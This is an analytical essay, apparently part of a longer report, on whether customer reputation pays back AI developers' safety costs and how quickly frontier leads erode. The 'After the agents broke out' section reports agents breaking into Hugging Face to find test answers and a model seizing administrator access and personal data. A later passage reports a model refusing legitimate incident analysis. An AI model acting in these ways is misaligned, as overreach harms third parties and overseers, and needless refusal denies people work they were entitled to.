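### What a good record is worth

Buyers often can't judge a product until they have used it, so a seller can charge for high quality and deliver low quality. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that a price premium can discourage this. A seller that earns a little extra on every sale would lose that extra income on future sales if buyers discovered the cheating and left.

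Suppose a careful product costs $100 a year to supply and a careless one $90, and buyers need a year to notice the difference. A seller that cuts corners saves $10 once and then loses its premium for good. Honest quality pays if

*yearly premium ÷ interest rate > one-time saving*

At an interest rate of 10%, a premium of $1 a year is worth $10 today, which just matches the saving. The seller therefore has to charge a little over $101 to have a reason to stay honest. Other circumstances change the premium it needs:

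| Situation | Yearly premium needed |
|---|---|
| Steady sales, buyers notice after 1 year | $1.00 |
| Sales grow 5% a year | $0.48 |
| 10% chance each year that the business ends | $2.22 |
| 50% chance each year that the business ends | $12.00 |
| Buyers notice only after 3 years | $3.31 |
| Buyers notice only after 10 years | $15.94 |

Growth lowers the premium needed to keep a developer honest, because most of the income from that premium is still to come. A developer whose sales will triple next year and then level off needs a premium of only 33 cents. A short horizon raises the premium needed. A developer that expects one firm to win the whole market within a couple of years, or that might run out of money before then, is closer to the fourth row. AI developers have both fast growth and a short horizon, so we can't tell from the theory alone how much they value their reputation.

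Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) explains why competition doesn't remove the premium. Buyers who have never heard of a newcomer pay it only $90, the price a careless firm gets, so it loses $10 on each customer in its first year. The later premium of $1 a year is a 10% return on that loss. In Shapiro's model, then, the premium repays what the firm spent to build its reputation but leaves no spare money with which to pull ahead.

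A developer's reputation can still grow as its model is used. If a model has done 100 jobs without a failure, a buyer can be about 95% sure that it fails on fewer than 3% of such jobs. After 10,000 jobs without a failure, that figure drops to 0.03%. The developer with the most customers builds this record fastest, so part of the advantage goes to the larger firm, whether or not it is the more careful one.

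### What the buyer can see

Buyers of AI models might reward reliability in daily use, security and privacy, or a low risk of catastrophe. They notice unreliable models quickly, since a programmer knows within minutes whether the code runs. Security and privacy take longer to judge, but a large customer can demand contract terms and inspections. The New Republic (2026) reports that two such customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

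Eight members of a group that studies risks to the financial system spent months working with Anthropic on what a bank would need before it ran the most capable models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). They wanted to know who holds the data and the encryption keys, and when a human may look at the data. These questions concern the bank's own exposure. The published list did not include whether the developer's next model could help someone build a biological weapon.

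A clean record is almost no evidence that a developer will avoid a catastrophe. By the same arithmetic as before, it would take about 3,000 years without an accident to rule out a yearly risk of one in a thousand. The harm would also fall mostly on people who never bought the model, so even a well-informed customer has little private reason to pay to prevent it.

Outside tests can reveal some of this hidden quality. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported on how ten chatbots responded to users planning violent attacks. According to The New Republic, Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help, and the only one that tried to dissuade the users. But a company that buys Claude to write software does not directly benefit from that result.

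Promises about future conduct are harder to check. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next level of safeguards, including the warning signs that would trigger it, before training models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released such a model without publishing the detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Few corporate buyers would have noticed, because the company's main page of policy changes didn't flag the dropped promise, although a linked marked-up document discussed it.

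Customers who did notice don't seem to have acted on it. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an outside grade of Anthropic's safety fell to 1.7 in October 2025, and in February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause. Its share of Ramp's business customers more than doubled between those dates and the spring.

### What business buyers say

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told *Fortune* that safety and sales go together because companies want models they can easily control and understand, though he has an obvious interest in this being true.

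Investors paid for the best-known buyer surveys. Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, questioned 600 US technology decision-makers for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Asked why they switched models, 46% named security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. Random error is at least four points, so the three reasons are statistically tied. The survey also combined security and safety in one answer, so a buyer worried about leaked customer records would choose the same option as one worried about rogue AI. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability.

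In an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes ranks "trust and accuracy" second among the hurdles Anthropic faces, after computing power and energy. He expects failures by AI agents to lead to legal liability, slower deployments and damaged trust among business customers. He also calls safety central to Anthropic's brand.

Buyers' behaviour gives weaker support. The Decoder reports that Anthropic took the lead among Ramp's customers in April 2026 while users were complaining loudly about outages and falling quality. Buyers say in surveys that reliability matters, but they seem to tolerate a good deal of unreliability if a model is capable enough.

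Anthropic uses safety as a selling point less than its image suggests. Mowshowitz thinks that in its prospectus the company plays down how much it is willing to give up for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal business.

### A safety rule that drove customers away

Security, privacy and protection against catastrophe can conflict, as they did in June 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days. Sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that deletes each exchange immediately can't detect the pattern. But many business customers had contracts under which Anthropic stored nothing.

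Anthropic wrote in a report that its data retention rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)" (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Competitors did not follow, and OpenAI announced its own no-storage option in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

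Help Net Security reports that regulated companies accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Adding Anthropic as a holder of sensitive data would have required them to notify their customers and rework contracts. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blamed Fable 5's disappointing uptake on its price and the data rules. Nobody has separated the two effects, so it is unknown how many customers Anthropic lost because of the rule.

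Anthropic backed down within three months. In September, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement and said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no storage until it was ready. Anthropic released an early version on 23 November. Customers still keep 30 days of data, but in their own cloud accounts and under their own keys. Software scans the data periodically and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, which can't read the underlying text.

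More than 100 customers helped with the design, though Help Net Security points out that they were a self-selected group of large buyers. Engineering has removed much of a safety cost, as it did with the classifiers. It may also have removed some of the safety, because alerting the customer works well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials but less well when the customer is misusing the model.

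Refusals have also damaged goodwill. By September, Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards on Mythos and Fable because customers complained about how often the models refused requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks* reports that when Hugging Face's security team asked a leading American model to help analyse the July break-in, the model refused to process the attackers' code. The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Zhipu, partly because it could run that model on its own systems. The refusal made the more cautious model less reliable for a buyer in that position.

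### After the agents broke out

The incidents of 2026 came closest yet to testing whether customers punish carelessness. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their security test. Anthropic disclosed cases of its own. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that in one, a model working on an impossible task found a stored password, took administrator control of an outside system and reached someone's personal data. A testing partner had left the internet connection on by mistake. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

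Demand barely changed. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* puts Anthropic's share of businesses at 43.5% in July, up 1.1 points, and Ramp recorded a further gain of 0.34 points in August. OpenAI underperformed in both months but recovered in September, and use of its Codex tool grew quickly. In October, according to Ramp, spending on tokens rose 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. If customers had been punishing the firm with the more notorious incident, spending should have grown faster for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

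Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1% of spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. The drop is consistent with a loss of confidence, but Ramp attributes it to companies moving to cheaper models.

Security professionals quoted in ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* also saw no retreat. "Nobody is walking away from open AI infrastructure," said Warren Olivier of the software company Cloudera. Most of these professionals work for firms that sell security or data products, so they gain if companies keep deploying agents and worry about the agents' risks.

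The weak reaction fits Klein and Leffler's theory, in which cheated buyers punish the seller. Here the victims were mostly outsiders, and the failures happened in tests of models with their safeguards loosened, so a company using Codex to fix its website learned little about Codex from them. Both leading suppliers had also had incidents, so an unhappy customer had no obviously safer alternative. Some customers may still react when long contracts come up for renewal, which monthly payment data would not show.

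### When one failure hurts everyone

A careful developer gains from a rival's failure only if buyers tell the two apart. Suppose both earn $10 billion a year and the rival has an accident that costs it $1 billion of sales. If those customers all move to the careful developer, it earns 22% more than the rival. If they stop buying AI instead, its advantage is 11%. If buyers lose equal faith in both firms, each earns $9 billion and the careful developer gains no advantage from its care.

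The 2007 toy recalls in the United States are evidence that such spillover can be large. Regulators recalled many toys that year, mostly because of lead. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (2012), Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman found that Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys were about 25% lower than in earlier years, even for manufacturers that had recalled nothing. Parents avoided the whole category because they couldn't see lead paint, just as buyers of AI models can't see most safety work.

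Anthropic expects the same in its own industry. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it warns investors that an incident at any frontier developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". No such fall has appeared so far. Paid adoption among US businesses has risen steadily since late 2022, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), although Ramp saw growth slow in August. An accident that directly hurt customers could well produce a different response.

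Advice to buyers weakens the reward further. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), executives at technology resellers and security vendors say that businesses can no longer assume a provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. A company that follows this advice buys its own controls and then has less reason to pay extra for a careful supplier.

A developer's reputation can also suffer for reasons unrelated to how careful it is. In February 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that such actions could damage its standing with customers whatever their outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

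### How much of the safety cost comes back?

No study has measured the premium that customers pay for a careful AI developer, but we can calculate how large it would have to be. The table shows the careful developer's long-run position if its reputation raises its revenue every year by the percentage on the left. The calculations use a feedback strength of 0.8, fivefold yearly growth in compute, and a revenue-to-compute elasticity of 0.8.

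| Extra revenue from reputation | Safety takes 10% of compute | Safety takes 1% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days behind | 11 days behind |
| 2% | 102 days behind | 7 days ahead |
| 5% | 75 days behind | 33 days ahead |
| 10% | 32 days behind | 76 days ahead |

A premium of about 1.3% offsets a safety share of 1%, while a share of 10% needs a premium of about 14%. Small premiums have large effects in the last column because the feedback enlarges leads as well as lags.

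The evidence seems to support a premium for reliability of 5% at most, and perhaps none. Buyers care about security and rank it level with price in surveys, but they kept buying through the outages and break-ins, and Anthropic's most ambitious monitoring rule lost it business until the company redesigned it. The premium could therefore plausibly cover cheap safeguards that customers notice and want, such as protection against stolen credentials. It is unlikely to cover the cost of a tenth of a developer's compute, or of months of waiting while engineers secure the next model, because customers see the delay but not the danger it avoids.

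Independent audits could raise the premium if buyers trusted them, because published results would let customers compare developers on risks that neither daily use nor a contract reveals. Customers would also have to care enough about harm to other people to pay to prevent it. If they don't, reputation weakens the effect of the other feedback loops but doesn't reverse it.

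## How often are leaders overtaken, and are frontier models becoming commodities?

Since early 2024, the best model has usually lost first place within weeks, models that anyone can download have caught up within months, and prices have fallen steeply. If feedback were strong enough to make a safety cost grow without limit, the best model should be harder to overtake than this.

### Seventeen leading models in 27 months

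On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

The index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on each one depends on the model's general capability, the benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores rise with capability (the slope):

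*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 145 would score 27%, one at 150 would score 50% and one at 155 would score 73%. Models at 170 and 175 would score 98% and 99%, so only a harder benchmark would clearly show which was better. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and scales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

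New benchmark results shift old scores slightly, and Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. In one version of the data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Epoch AI's updated version, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead. Each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

Fable 5 still led in early August 2026, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 had come within 1.5 points of it. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which uses different tests, scored Astra level with Fable 5 on coding, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

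The lead can change hands often just because developers release models at different times, without a weaker developer catching up. Suppose two equally good developers each release a model every four months, two months apart, and both improve by 14 points a year. First place then changes hands every two months, and each new leader is 2.3 points ahead. The real figures are similar, with new leaders ahead by a median of 2 points. The seven-week turnover is therefore good evidence that the top developers are close together, but little evidence of how they would recover from a real setback.

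### How followers catch up

Open models give a better measure of recovery, because their developers started well behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the frontier was not clearly ahead of it. The average lag was four months, or 8 points. The lag was six months under a stricter test that required the open model to have the higher score. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months, or about 7 points.

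The gap may have narrowed a little since then. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about four and a half months after a closed model first passed K3's score. By the stricter test, that lag is shorter than the spring average.

These figures probably make open models look better than they are, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones that their developers can train towards. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and the best of them was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

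Many of these followers have perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI examined how they might make up for this shortfall and whether each method helps followers more than leaders.

Followers can try to find better methods. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to take risks on ideas that save compute, as DeepSeek has done. But the leaders can test more ideas and hire most of the people they want. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern language model.

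Copying a method is easier than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months of its release and from limited public information. But a follower that knows the method still needs perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader continues to advance. Researchers who change jobs also carry ideas both to and from the leader, and leaders can study open models more easily than followers can study closed ones.

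Training on a leader's output is the clearest advantage followers have. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Smaller models trained this way retain less of the leader's ability. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a model nearly as large scored 72.6% and one about a twenty-fifth of R1's size scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this method cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

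Followers can also get more compute. Chinese developers can rent chips through the cloud, smuggle them, or wait for better domestic ones. Export controls limit the first two, and Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

The observed lag gives a rough check on this. If chips and better methods together raise the frontier's effective compute 15-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be about 310 days behind. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to only 2.5 to 5 times less effective compute, so catching up has made up a factor of two to four of the tenfold gap. This assumes that the best open developers have a tenth of the leaders' compute, which is uncertain for the larger ones, such as Alibaba.

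### What has happened to prices

The price per token of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer that held back a finished model for six weeks would have to sell it for about 13% less. Epoch AI also found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year, and concluded that a developer can't rely for long on a fixed level of capability.

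Companies now pay less per token even though they use newer models. Ramp's index of the effective price per million tokens fell 41%, from a 2026 peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. Some of the fall came from customers moving to cheaper models, as the share of tokens from frontier models dropped from its August peak of 53% to 45%. If a frontier token costs three times as much as a standard one, that shift lowers the average price by only about 8%, so price cuts probably explain most of the fall.

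Kharazian told Fortune that this was a "crack in the AI thesis" but not a disaster. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, had noticed a fall in a separate measure of spending in June. It attributed the fall to a split between frontier AI, which a few technology-heavy firms buy, and the everyday AI that others use.

Prices for the top models can still rise. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop reports that on Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra used fewer tokens than Sol for similar performance but still cost more overall. On the coding index, Astra matched Fable 5 at a lower cost. So whether a new model makes work cheaper depends on the task and the model the customer used before.

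The cost of failure complicates the comparison further. PitchBook (2026) analysed a typical agent task that takes 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. At those quantities one attempt costs $1.20 on Astra and $0.48 on Sol. Suppose, for illustration, that Astra succeeds 90% of the time and Sol 75%:

| Average cost of a finished task | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | $1.33 | $0.64 |
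| Tokens plus $5 of staff time to check each attempt | $6.89 | $7.31 |

Sol is much cheaper if a computer can check the result, and slightly more expensive if a person has to. The calculation assumes that each retry has the same chance of success. PitchBook points out that a model which misreads a task tends to misread it again, so in practice retries help the cheaper model less than calculated.

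### Has the frontier model become a commodity?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a single-author preprint from March, argues that commoditization has already happened. According to Grogan, training costs rose from roughly $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3 to $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5, but each step brought a smaller gain. DeepSeek then matched o1 at a reported cost of under $6 million, using published methods. GPT-5 took less compute in pretraining than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it. Grogan concludes that training ever larger models no longer protects a developer from competition, and that the profits will go to the companies that build applications.

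The evidence for diminishing returns is weak. Grogan cites scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which rose from about 70% to GPT-4's 86.4%. The 70% was GPT-3.5's score, and the earlier GPT-3 scored only about 44%. The gain from 70% looks small only because scores can't go above 100%. The error rate fell from about 30% to 13.6%, so GPT-4 made fewer than half as many mistakes as GPT-3.5.

DeepSeek's cost is also a poor guide to what a competitor has to spend. Epoch AI thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated, and found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Developers can shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but reinforcement learning also needs a lot of it. In an essay published a month after Grogan's paper, but not written as a reply, Epoch AI concludes that compute remains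 the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier.

The market has since moved partly in Grogan's direction. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In July, open models handled more than a third of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, at about a seventh of the price of frontier models. But at most 6.4% of the Ramp customers that pay for AI used open models in August.

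On the price pattern used earlier, a lag of 8 points should lower the price by about 27%, but the actual discount is 86%. A likely reason is that any cloud company can host an open model, so hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of the chips. This is full commodity pricing, but for models a few months behind the frontier.

Anthropic's models have not followed this pattern. Vercel reports that Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on Vercel's gateway in every month it measured, including July, when Anthropic's models accounted for 29.8% of tokens. The average Claude token that month therefore cost at least 3.5 times as much as the average token from other developers. Vercel found that this premium widened as prices fell. The gateway's users are developers who can change models easily, and 81% of July's tokens ran on models that had not been on the gateway six months before.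 These customers changed models quickly but continued to spend most of their money on Anthropic's.

Profit margins can also hold while prices fall, if costs fall too. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a batch of tokens that costs $4 to serve. If the price halves and better methods cut the cost to $1.50, the margin rises from 60% to 70%. But the developer keeps only $3.50 instead of $6, so it has to sell 1.7 times as many tokens to pay for the same research. Anthropic's wide margins in the first half of 2026 came before most of the summer's price cuts.

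### Who fell out of the leading group

The 17 leading models came from three developers. In eight of the 17 changes at the top, one OpenAI model replaced another. Between Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5, OpenAI held first place about 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google 5%.

The next table covers more developers. It shows how many points each developer's best model was behind the leader on Epoch AI's scores, counting only models released by 31 July of the year.

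| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Google | 2.8 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 14.5 | 8.2 |
| xAI | no score | 0.6 | 8.6 |
| Mistral | 2.5 | 12.2 | 20.0 |
| Alibaba | 4.7 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek | 5.4 | 5.5 | 8.1 |

Five developers were within 3 points of the lead in 2024, four in 2025 and only two in 2026. This drop overstates how far rivals have fallen behind, because the frontier now moves faster. It has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag therefore meant a gap of about 3.5 points at the old pace and means about 8 at the new one. Google, Meta and xAI were 8 to 9 points behind in July 2026, or roughly seven months. Google has probably recovered since, given Jefferies' view of Gemini Neon in November.

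Meta fell further behind because of a weak generation of models. Llama 3.1 was a point behind the best model in July 2024. Llama 4 trailed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 11.6 points at its release in April 2025, largely because competitors had moved to reasoning models and Llama 4 was not one. Meta's advertising income then let it hire expensively and build a new laboratory, and it has regained some of the lost ground.

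xAI had plenty of compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimates give its Grok 4 about seven and a half times the training compute of GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points higher. A developer can therefore lose more ground through an inefficient recipe than a safety share of 10% or even 50% would cost it.

Mistral has had neither a large second business nor frontier-scale compute, and it has fallen further behind every year. The index may exaggerate this, because it covers only models with enough public benchmark results and may have missed Mistral's best models.

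### Leads that customers cannot see

Epoch AI can only score models that developers release or that have enough published results. Amodei says Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026, four months before it released Fable 5. In those months OpenAI took or extended first place with three models. Fable 5 scored 6.3 points more than the best model on sale in early February, a gap equal to more than five months of progress at the recent pace. Anthropic's private lead was probably smaller, since it had four months to improve the model before release and OpenAI had unreleased models of its own.

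Customers and investors mostly respond to models they can use or test, so turnover on the public index is fair evidence about the feedback loops that run through revenue and funding. It is much weaker evidence about the research loop, because a developer's own researchers can use unreleased models. Leaders could be extending their advantage in research without changing places on the index.

### What turnover implies for the feedback strength

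GPT-4's long lead allows a simple test of feedback strength. Just before Claude 3 Opus came out, every rival was almost a year behind on the public index. By June 2026, that lag would have grown to about 440 days if the feedback strength were 1.1 a year, or shrunk to about 210 days at 0.8 and about 70 at 0.5. In fact, Anthropic was level with OpenAI by then, or slightly ahead.

Part of that recovery came from luck or from skill unrelated to feedback, as with the success of Claude Code. The recovery also looks larger because the starting lag was measured on the day before a release, when it was longest. Even so, a feedback strength well above 1 is hard to reconcile with this recovery or with Anthropic's revenue gains.

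Copying explains some of the difference between this record and the loops' combined strength of about 0.8. For open-model developers, it seems to remove a third or more of the lag that their shortage of compute would otherwise cause. Firms a few weeks apart have less to learn from each other, so the reduction is probably smaller for them. If copying removes a fifth of a lag each year, the strength falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and a 10% safety share leads to a long-run lag of 67 days instead of 120.

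Below the leading group, whether a developer catches up depends on who funds it. Meta's gap to the frontier nearly halved in a year, while Mistral's rose from 2.5 points to 12.2 and then to 20.0. Mistral's second increase was 0.8 times the first, which would be its feedback strength if the new ground it lost, apart from feedback, were the same each year. If the gap is instead measured as the time since the frontier passed Mistral's best score, it rose from 3.7 months to 10.6 and then to 19.4, and the same calculation gives 1.3. Three observations are too few to tell whether the gap will settle.

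Because of open models, a long lag is more dangerous than one would expect from the averages. A developer two months behind the frontier still sells a better model than any its customers can download. Once it is four to seven months behind, they can get similar quality from open models at about a seventh of the frontier price, and its revenue could collapse within a few quarters. At a feedback strength of 0.64, a careful developer that gives up a tenth of its compute does not fall that far behind. At 0.8, its long-run lag would be 120 days, or about four months, and without another business to pay for its compute, it would then have little chance of recovering.
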